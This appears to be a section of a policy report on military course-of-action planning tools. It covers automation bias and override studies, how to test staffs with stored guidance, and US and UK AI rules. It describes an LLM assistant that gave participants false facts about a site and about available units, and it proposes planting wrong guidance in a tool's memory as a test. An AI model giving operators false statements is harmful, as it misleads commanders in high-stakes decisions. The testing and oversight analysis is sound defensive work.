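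Where an entry is stored should depend on its content. Anything that can change a ranking, including the commander's own priorities, belongs in the shared memory, where the whole staff can see and challenge it. Other entries, such as how an officer likes the map laid out, can go in personal memory.

The choice between automatic reuse and reuse on request involves a similar compromise. Officers who have to search for old guidance often won't, as happened with the neglected military collections of lessons. Automatic reuse removes the need to search, but a false match can then change the ranking before anyone has checked the match.

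For most guidance, the tool should search automatically but ask before it changes a score. To limit questions, it can ask only when the guidance would change the top-ranked plan or remove a plan from the list, and show other guidance in a panel that officers can open. Binding limits from higher headquarters should apply without a question, because forgetting one could be far worse than seeing one when it isn't needed.

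## What override and stored guidance do to operators' reliance

A promise that people can overrule a planning tool has value only if they overrule it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. An officer who must approve each reuse of old guidance can still click "yes" every time, or "no" every time.

Researchers disagree about which of those errors is the bigger problem, and they have little evidence about planning itself. Most experiments have studied people identifying aircraft, judging strikes or playing a game, and very few have studied officers choosing between plans.

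### Three views of the override

The first argument for relying on the override is that a commander who can reject every plan still decides what the force does and is responsible for it. Commanders have always worked this way with human staffs, and nobody thinks an operations officer's recommendation takes the decision away from the commander. Officers may also have information that the tool lacks, as the child-welfare screeners did when they departed from faulty risk scores. Hochfellner (2026) argues in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that AI can increasingly support and even emulate parts of operational planning, and that military schools should teach officers to use it without weakening the primacy of human decisions. On this view, officers who override badly need better training.

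Critics reply that commanders cannot meaningfully use an override if they have no time to think. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. An article for the Modern War Institute describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted its answer and move on. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, AI takes over technical detail so that people can, ideally, concentrate on larger choices. But officers who no longer handle that detail also have less to check a recommendation against.

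A very reliable tool may make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, an officer may not see a mistake for weeks and has little reason to keep looking. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) raises a separate concern that these systems increase the speed and scale at which a force can generate and attack lawful targets. An operator's right to reject any one target does not limit the total number attacked.

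Others think people overrule good advice too often. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites a study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation.

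*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* also explains why rational workers could override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. If only skilled workers overrode it, each override would be a sign of skill, so less skilled workers would start overriding too in order to look skilled. A worker who never overrides may also find it hard to justify keeping the job. If this applies to a headquarters, counting overrides as evidence of independent thinking would encourage officers to make bad ones.

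### An assistant that people could ignore

An experiment by the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, let people freely disregard an AI assistant. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten CAE employees, none of whom reported any military experience, to protect a secure site in a simulation. They commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle, and had to investigate and then resolve threats such as intruders.

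The assistant used three language models. One wrote a complete plan at the start, another turned it into a suggested next step whenever the situation changed, and the third answered questions. Participants gave all the orders themselves. Each person worked with and without the assistant, in an easy version with five threats and a hard one with 14.

Most of the assistant's suggestions looked credible to the researchers, but people made little use of it. On average, they gave four yes-or-no replies per session and asked roughly one real question. They still spent around a fifth of their time looking at its text, and correspondingly less time watching the map.

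| Result in the hard version | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time spent looking at the map | 386 seconds | 312 seconds |

The fall in investigations, about two of the 14 threats, was statistically significant. Price and colleagues describe performance as comparable overall, which fits the number of threats resolved but not the number investigated. They suggest that reading the assistant's text distracted people from the map.

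People lost time reading the assistant's advice whether or not they accepted it, so being free to ignore it did not protect them from its effects. A planning tool that sends an officer a stream of suggestions could slow the officer down in the same way, and its record of accepted and rejected suggestions would not show the lost time.

The assistant also made false statements. It said the main entrance was on the north side of the site, where there was water, and when someone asked for more armed units, it said there were more, although there was only one. Participants trusted it less in the hard version (52.5 out of 100) than in the easy one (70).

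Results from ten novices can't show how a trained staff would behave. The task was also simple, since most threats required sending the right unit and leaving it there. The assistant did not know where the units were, and one that did might have been useful enough to justify the attention it took.

### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test whether people follow bad advice. Participants saw partly or fully obscured pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the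 adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People's background in AI and their skill at the task both affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed 18% of their answers, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

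These rates measure reliance, not error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. They suggest that giving headquarters staff a single afternoon of AI training could raise officers' confidence in the tool before they have learned its limits. However, the study compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone through a course.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and allowing for differences such as age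 and practice scores, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, which would support the view that people overrule too often. But there is a problem with these figures. The researchers say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, so the number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind should be:

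236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

Kahn and colleagues report 516, almost all of them. The 44.4% therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping that correct answer was counted as rejecting the advice. The true rate of rejecting good advice could be much lower. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a cadet's confidence in their first answer.

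The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to receive AI training. They were also better at the task than the public (77% correct in practice, against 52%) and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Even so, Defense One put the claim about training in its headline: *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at present.

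Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The cadets were trusting a label, because the researchers had randomised the adviser's accuracy and the "well-tested" one was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good calibration, which it might be in real life. But a planning tool that displays "fully tested" could also gain trust from the label alone, even if nobody had tested it on river crossings.

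### Distrust among serving soldiers

The largest military study points towards distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and adding explanations reduced that aversion.

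According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, the experiments compared recommendations from AI with recommendations from human analysts, and the preference for humans shrank when participants could see more of the source data. That preference would be a mistake only if the AI's advice was at least as good as the analysts', and soldiers may have good reason to demand more from an algorithm before a strike that could kill many civilians. Similarly, an explanation that raises acceptance of AI advice is an improvement only if it raises acceptance of sound advice more than of unsound advice.

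The finding also seems to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza. Another of Schneier's readers quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, and wonders whether people behave differently when they know researchers are studying them. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, say the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important decision came earlier, when someone set the threshold, and the operator's override could do little to change it.

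Some people may ignore a tool rather than trust or distrust it. Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations that required moral decisions about lethal force, and found that people may not consider a tool's data at all. A planning tool's log could record an officer as having rejected advice that the officer never read.

### How an override can increase reliance

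An override may also change how willing people are to use the tool. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people lose confidence in an AI system more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes. But Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly.

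*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists control over an algorithm's output among the main ways to reduce people's reluctance to use the algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that people who can choose and set up a forecasting model are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments to its forecasts.

This is good news if the tool is better than the person, but the same control could increase reliance on a bad tool. Suppose an officer working alone picks the better of two plans 70% of the time. Adding an override makes the officer more comfortable with the tool and raises the share of decisions in which they follow it from 50% to 75%. If following the tool has nothing to do with whether it is right in that case, the results are:

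| How often the tool is right | Good choices before the override | Good choices after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 55% | 62.5% | 58.75% |

The override improves decisions with the better tool and worsens them with the other, although the officer behaves the same way with both. A vendor could truthfully report that acceptance rose after it added an override, and the buyer would still not know whether the override had improved or worsened decisions.

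Small adjustments are a particular concern because an officer who has moved the tool's river crossing by 500 metres may come to think of the plan as their own and stop questioning it. Nobody seems to have tested this with planners, but in an experiment by Clare and colleagues, the people with the most flexible controls were also the most confident, and they performed no better than the others.

### Correcting the wrong adviser

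Operators can also override the wrong part of the system. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes and decided every minute how many should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made recommendations about defence and another about attack. Players could ignore both, and saw their final score only when the game ended.

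The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players generally scored higher if they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack made less difference to the score.

Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 players. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one, even when they left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they were significantly more likely to keep their timing (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser because the delay made it hard to see which decision had caused the loss.

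Players who had just lost may instead have held aircraft back out of caution, without blaming the attack adviser. Parakh and Feigh infer blame from what the players changed, and they sorted the players' moves into strategies themselves. All the players were video gamers, not officers. But whatever the players were thinking, their correction often didn't address the main problem.

A planning staff may wait a long time to learn whether a decision worked, and a failure can have many possible causes. Suppose one part of a tool times the artillery for a crossing and another chooses the route. The crossing fails because the artillery stops too early, but the staff blame the route and override the tool's choice next time. If the tool stores that override, it will steer later staffs away from a good route and keep the bad artillery timing.

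### When the tool returns an officer's own view

Stored guidance can affect reliance even when the tool has recorded it correctly. One danger is that officers take their own earlier opinion for independent evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer thinks there is a 60% chance that an enemy reserve is on the southern bank, and a separate source that is right 80% of the time agrees. The officer should now put the chance at:

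(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

If the tool is only repeating the officer's own stored estimate, the chance should stay at 60%. The on-screen line "Reserve likely on southern bank" looks the same whether it repeats that estimate or comes from a separate source. An officer who mistakes it for a second source goes from 60% to 86% without learning anything, and a second repetition would take them to 96%. The danger is greater for a colleague, who may not know that the tool and the intelligence officer are the same source. The display should therefore show the author stored with each entry.

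The closest experimental evidence comes from Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's 2024 study of feedback loops between human and AI bias. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further towards sad, and new participants who worked with it became more biased. Because the bias originally came from other people, the experiment is more like a staff inheriting a predecessor's guidance than an officer who sees their own guidance.

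Parakh and Feigh cite related research in which systems that closely match a user's preferences reinforced the user's existing beliefs. Language models with memory add to this reinforcement when they agree with a user's stored views. Parakh and Feigh also cite a study in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the AI more than people who first saw an incorrect one. An officer whose first few pieces of stored guidance turn out well may therefore stop checking the rest.

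Stored guidance also saves officers from having to make the same correction repeatedly. Suppose the tool wrongly puts the town bridge first each time it recalculates, and the officer catches this 95% of the time. Over 20 recalculations, the chance of catching it every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A stored correction removes the risk of missing it and leaves the officer free to look for other mistakes. It also reduces the number of overrides, which someone reading the log could mistake for growing trust in the tool.

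The remaining concern is that operators may lose practice. If the tool always applies an old warning about missiles near a landing zone, new officers may never learn to ask about missiles on their own. They would then be ill-equipped to notice when the tool lacks a relevant warning.

Very little of this has evidence from people who plan military operations:

| Effect | Nearest evidence | Status for military planners |
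|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tool's omissions | Hayes and colleagues: 18 Army and Air Force personnel listing enemy plans | Measured, but with only a few cases |
| Following wrong AI advice | Kahn and colleagues: 236 cadets identifying aircraft | Inferred from a simpler task |
| Distrusting AI recommendations | *Black Box Warfare*: 2,015 Israeli personnel judging strikes | Measured in soldiers, inferred for planning |
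| Losing attention to an assistant | Price and colleagues: ten civilians | Inferred |
| Using a tool more because it is adjustable | Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey: research on algorithm aversion | Inferred |
| Correcting the wrong adviser | Parakh and Feigh: 26 video gamers | Inferred |
| Taking a stored view for independent evidence | Glickman and Sharot: judgements of faces | Inferred |
| Saving repeated corrections | Arithmetic and research on forecasting | Inferred |
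| Losing practice in judging | Argument only | Inferred |

### Command intuition

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make the fullest argument about lost practice. They start from *coup d'œil*, a term used by the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Talent for it varies, but everyone has to develop it by making judgements under uncertainty. A commander who keeps deferring to recommendations gets less of that practice, so the harm could build up even if every recommendation were good.

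They are also concerned that if many headquarters use similar models, fewer people will think differently enough to recognise deception or surprise. They add that the system's design may settle political and ethical questions in ways commanders can't see, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Stored guidance could strengthen both effects, because it spreads one staff's judgement to others and builds some of the choices into a ranking where they are hard to see.

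The argument about practice is plausible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat support it mainly with theory. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate far lower figures, 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, so the 60–80% range can't apply generally. The research also doesn't show whether people's judgement gets worse over the years, because it measures only how they respond to advice today.

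One reply is that commanders have never judged a battle from raw information. The intelligence section decides which reports matter, the operations officer screens out weak plans, and the commander sees a short briefing. If intuition can develop under those conditions, it isn't clear why a software filter would destroy it. A tool might help by showing the commander options that a cautious staff would have dropped.

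This reply works better for today's commanders than for future ones. A commander can ask an intelligence officer why a report is missing from the briefing, and may know from experience that this officer tends to overestimate the enemy. More importantly, the officers who do the filtering are learning to command. A major who has spent years deciding which plans deserve the commander's attention has practised the judgement that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want to protect. If software takes over the filtering, the major loses that practice, even though the commander may notice little difference.

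Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system that learn from each other while planning a strike. The officer's expertise rose in the first 30 minutes of the simulation. But their equation makes expertise grow with feedback from the AI and shrink with mental workload, and it has no term for practice the officer loses when the AI does the work. The simulation therefore can't show whether lost practice erodes expertise, the effect that worries Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, and it involved no human participants.

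Until there is evidence, both sides could accept some measures to keep officers practised in using their own judgment. Hochfellner wants planning exercises to include mandatory periods of reflection, so that officers examine the tool's advice and their own reasoning. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to challenge plans routinely, record how they reached decisions and be able to work without the software. A headquarters could combine these ideas by having junior officers filter plans by hand in some exercises, with the tool's ranking and stored guidance hidden until they have explained their choice.

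## Testing and approving a tool that changes with use

A headquarters has to test its officers and the tool together to find out whether the officers still judge plans well. Many tools log the share of recommendations that staff override, but that figure is a poor substitute for a test.

### Why the override rate says little

Two staffs each review the same 200 recommendations, of which 160 are sound and 40 are not.

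| | Staff A | Staff B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound recommendations overridden | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 8 of 160 | 32 of 160 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Unsound plans let through | 8 | 32 |

The two staffs have the same override rate, but staff B lets through four times as many unsound plans as staff A. A staff that rejected one recommendation in five at random would, on average, do as well as staff B. Staff B made 64 wrong decisions, compared with staff A's 16, and would have made only 40 by accepting every recommendation.

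Researchers still propose the override rate as a measure. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision aid for Brazil's armed forces that nobody has yet built. Its test plan counts the override rate and the time to approval as the burden of human oversight. A headquarters could therefore improve its results by getting officers to stop overriding the aid.

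A better test separately reports the share of unsound recommendations a staff rejects and the share of sound ones it accepts. Staff A rejected 80% of the unsound recommendations and accepted 95% of the sound ones, while staff B rejected 20% and accepted 80%. Either share alone is easy to manipulate, because a staff can score 100% on the first by rejecting every recommendation, or on the second by accepting every one.

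The commander should decide how much each kind of error matters. If carrying out an unsound plan does ten times as much harm as discarding a sound one, staff B's errors cause 32 × 10 + 32 = 352 units of harm. Rejecting all 200 recommendations would cause 160 units, but the staff would have to do all the planning by hand.

Testers should also measure the time to override, from when the officer could first have known that the recommendation was unsound to when the rejection takes effect. If an officer takes six minutes to notice the patrol's report and ten seconds to press the button, the tool needs a better display of reports, but if the officer notices immediately and then spends six minutes looking through menus, it needs a better control. Testers should also count the officers who tried to override and gave up, because a log of completed overrides leaves them out.

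Finally, testers need to check whether each override reached the final order. If the order-writing software used an old copy of the ranking for four of staff A's 32 correct rejections, twelve unsound plans would go out instead of eight. The share of unsound recommendations that staff A stopped would fall from 80% to 70%. The officers at Fort Leavenworth met a similar fault when their edits to the timetable did not change the sketch. Testers therefore have to read the orders as well as the log. They should also judge the plan the staff chose instead, since it may be worse than the rejected one.

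These measures are harder to take when the tool is good. If 98% of its recommendations are sound, 200 of them contain only four unsound ones. With 40 unsound recommendations, the margin of error on staff A's 80% is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12

The margin of error is 12 percentage points either way with 40 decisions, and it would be about 39 with four. Even the 12-point margin is too narrow, because 40 decisions by one staff are not independent and are weak evidence about other staffs.

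Testers have to plant unsound recommendations, along with evidence that would let an attentive officer spot the faults. But officers who expect a fault in every fifth plan will look harder than they normally would. Spreading the planted faults over several weeks of routine exercises takes longer but gives a more realistic result.

### When experts disagree about soundness

The two shares are meaningful only if somebody knows which recommendations were sound. Some faults are easy to establish, such as a plan that needs two floating bridges when the brigade has one. That plan is unsound whatever anyone thinks of the manoeuvre. Most of the planted faults should be factual errors like this.

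Experienced planners can reasonably disagree about whether a plan takes too much risk, and the percentage of plans on which they agree makes a panel look more consistent than it is. Two experts who each call 80% of plans sound would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement beyond chance is:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. It is 0 when experts agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

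The experts should grade the plans independently, without knowing the outcome or, as in CADET's test, whether a person or software wrote each plan. Testers can then classify each plan as sound, unsound or disputed, without settling disputes by majority vote.

For example, the experts might agree that 140 of 200 plans are sound and 30 are unsound, but disagree about the other 30. Suppose a staff rejected 24 of the 30 unsound plans, or 80%, and 12 of the disputed ones. If the 18 disputed plans it accepted were unsound and the 12 it rejected were sound, the staff caught 24 of 48 unsound plans, or 50%. If it judged every disputed plan correctly, it caught 36 of 42, or 86%. A vendor that advertises the 80% should also publish the 50% to 86% range.

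Braga and colleagues would have experts write their own COAs and compare the tool's with them. Precision is the share of the tool's COAs that match an expert's, and recall is the share of the experts' COAs that the tool found. If the experts write four COAs and the tool offers five, three of which match, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. These measures are quick to calculate, but like the staff-college trial's equivalence score, they penalise the tool for good ideas that people missed. The experts should therefore judge the unmatched COAs before anyone counts them as errors.

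### Testing whether steering works

A steering test checks whether the plan changes as the officer instructed, and only in that way. Testers should first run the same request several times with no new instruction, because a language model may produce a different plan each time.

Suppose a plan contains 50 orders and the officer tells the tool to delay the artillery by an hour. Four orders should change, and two more may reasonably change because they depend on the artillery. The tool changes three of the four, and also seven of the 44 that should have stayed the same. If an average of five of those 44 orders change when the tool is rerun without the instruction, the instruction probably caused about two of the seven unwanted changes. Testers should read all seven, because the count doesn't show what changed, such as whether an order now sends a battalion through a town.

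The instructions should include some that are awkward or wrong:

- The officer gives the same instruction in different words. The plan should change in the same way.
- The officer withdraws an instruction. Its effects should disappear.
- The officer asks for something impossible. The tool should report this and not quietly substitute something else.
- The officer sets a limit and then makes ten unrelated edits. The limit should still hold at the end.
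- The officer misreads the map and gives a harmful instruction. Testers should record whether the tool or the officer catches the mistake.

Several officers should write their own instructions for part of the test, instead of using a script as in the COA-GPT experiment.

### Testing the memory

Testers should run the same scenarios with the memory off, with it on, and with it on after they have planted wrong guidance. The stored guidance should apply in half of the scenarios. The other half should be near misses, such as a helicopter landing that resembles an earlier one except that the enemy has no missiles. These invented results show why the two halves need separate scores:

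| Memory | Sound recommendations where the guidance applies | Sound recommendations in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| On | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| On, with wrong guidance planted | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the memory on, the tool made five more sound recommendations where the guidance applied and five fewer in the near misses. The total is 28 out of 40 with the memory on or off, so a report that gave only totals would suggest that the memory made no difference.

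Whether the memory is worth having depends on how often near misses occur in service. If they make up 30% of the cases where the tool retrieves guidance, its recommendations are sound 76% of the time with memory and 66% without. If they make up 70%, the figures are 64% with memory and 74% without.

The guidance that testers plant should include a false fact, a true fact with too wide a scope, and a fact that was true last month but no longer is. Some of it should carry a senior officer's name. Testers should score the staff's final choice as well as the tool's recommendation, because a staff that catches the wrong guidance has used the tool well.

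Afterwards, the testers withdraw the planted guidance and repeat the scenarios. If the results don't return to their earlier level, allowing for normal variation between runs, some of the wrong guidance probably remains elsewhere in the tool. Testers should also compare the tool with its memory off against a freshly installed copy, because switching the memory off might hide the stored notes without undoing their effects on the weights.

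Each staff should use a different scenario for each of the three memory settings, because officers will remember a scenario they have already worked through. The scenarios should be similar in difficulty, and the order of the settings should vary between staffs. Varying the order avoids the flaw in the Air Force's DASH-1 experiment, in which crews always used the software second.

### New operators and missing tools

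The officers who stored the guidance know what they meant by it, so testing only those officers makes the stored guidance look safer than it is. Testers should also bring in staffs who inherit the guidance. They should show some of these staffs the reasons for each entry and others only its effect on the ranking, and put a few wrong entries in each set. They should then compare the share of wrong entries that each group challenges and the share of correct ones it keeps.

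How newcomers learn the tool may also affect the results. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from a university played a surveillance game alongside a software-controlled aircraft. Players could let it fly on its own, set its priorities or override it. Beforehand, one group read a six-page description of the software, another had a practice round with the aircraft, and a control group did neither.

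Players who read the documents adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but they also avoided risks, which kept their scores down. Those who practised were more willing to experiment with the controls but reported a weaker understanding of how the software worked. Most participants found the software's exact formulas too complex to use during the game. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration.

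A four-minute game is very different from brigade planning, but a headquarters could run a similar comparison at a handover. One incoming staff would get a written file of the stored guidance, another would get a practice problem in which one guidance entry is wrong, and a third would get both.

Testers should also measure how well staffs plan without the tool, because a network can fail or a vendor's safety filter can block the work. Staffs should plan by hand before they adopt the tool and again after six months with it, and comparison staffs who never had the tool should do so at the same two times. If the tool's users find 14 of 20 planted problems in the first test and 10 in the second, while the comparison staffs go from 14 to 13, the tool probably accounts for about three of the users' four additional misses.

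Users who plan worse than before when the tool is taken away may be out of practice, or they may lack knowledge that now exists only in the tool. To find out which, testers can give half of the users a printed copy of the stored guidance. If those users do as well as before, the headquarters needs to print the guidance regularly. If they don't, its officers need more practice planning by hand.

### Approving something that keeps changing

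A test shows how the tool behaved on the day it was tested. Each stored correction can change what the tool does later, so after a few weeks the staff may be using a version that nobody has tested.

Testing every combination of corrections is impractical. Twenty corrections, each of which may or may not affect a given plan, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. At one minute each, the tests would take two years. Testing each correction alone and then every pair takes 20 + 190 = 210 runs, or three and a half hours, but could miss a fault that appears only when three corrections combine.

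One solution is to freeze each release. The tool collects corrections, but they don't affect its rankings until engineers have tested them in the next version. The staff therefore use the same version that the approving office tested. The disadvantage is that corrections wait an average of 45 days if there is a release every 90 days. Officers can still override individual plans, but they may have to make the same correction many times. The contract also has to lock the version of any outside language model, because the vendor could otherwise change the tool's behaviour by updating the model, even if the stored guidance stayed the same.

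Another solution is to limit what the tool may learn. It could update travel times within set bounds, for example, but never change a veto. Limiting the size of each update gives only partial protection, because a small update can still change which plan ranks first. At the river crossing, plan B led plan A by 0.04, so a correction worth 0.05 would be enough to reverse their order. It is safer to require approval for any learned update that would change the top-ranked plan.

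If the tool ranks plans by a weighted sum, testers can check a whole range of permitted weights by testing only the extremes. Plan A's lead over plan B changes linearly with each weight, so if A leads at every combination of the highest and lowest permitted weights, it also leads everywhere in between. With three weights, testers need to check only 2³ = 8 combinations. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model's assessments because they do not change in this regular way.

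Continuous re-testing allows faster learning. The tool runs a fixed set of scenarios after every stored correction and suspends the correction if a result gets worse. False alarms are a serious problem. If each of 200 tests has a 1% chance of failing at random, the chance of at least one false alarm per run is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repeating each failed test helps separate random failures from real ones. Automatic tests also cover only the software, so the headquarters still needs regular trials with people.

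The Pentagon is moving towards continuous testing for software in general. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new instruction that connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that deliver code. But an officer's correction may enter a planning tool as data rather than code, and so bypass the pipeline. The tool therefore needs a separate trigger for re-testing when its memory changes.

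A memo on counter-drone systems that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September is a possible model, though it does not cover planning tools. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

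This could work for a planning tool if the approving office defined "material change" beforehand. A new language model, a lifted veto and a different top-ranked plan in any test scenario should each count as one. The approval could also expire after 90 days or 50 new corrections, whichever comes first.

For most headquarters, the model and the scoring formula should stay frozen between releases. Local facts, such as a blocked road, can take effect immediately because they apply to one place and expire. Guidance that would change rankings in later missions should wait for a re-test.

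### What the rules require

Governments wrote many of the relevant rules with weapons in mind, and those rules fit planning tools awkwardly. The best-known American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing before a weapon enters service and again after changes to it.

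The re-testing rule would suit a tool that learns, but the directive covers weapon systems, which do not normally include software that proposes where a brigade should cross a river. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would include software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, but even that would leave out most planning tools. A tool that turns the artillery part of a plan directly into fire missions is harder to classify, because it begins to do the work of a weapon system.

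The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a buyer should check which version is in force.

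Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026).

Trump's memorandum applies more directly to planning tools than the weapons directive does, because its policy covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt. It requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A planning tool would arguably fail that standard if staff could override a ranking but couldn't find the stored guidance behind it.

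The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers a vendor's unannounced updates, but not the changes that accumulate from officers' corrections. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. As a presidential directive, the memorandum binds the agencies, but nobody can use it to sue the government.

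Weaker policies can have little effect. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and that four said their requirements did not align with the tenets.

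Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but continuous re-testing will not happen if nobody is assigned to monitor the tool.

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024. It treats dependability as a responsibility throughout a system's life, which suits a tool that changes in service better than a single approval would. Before fielding a planning tool that stores operator guidance, a project team should therefore decide who will monitor that guidance and which changes will trigger a new assessment. JSP 936 is internal policy, so it binds the ministry's staff and reaches vendors mainly through their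 contracts.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions legally requires parties to the protocol that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, but the United States, which is not, reviews weapons under its own policies.

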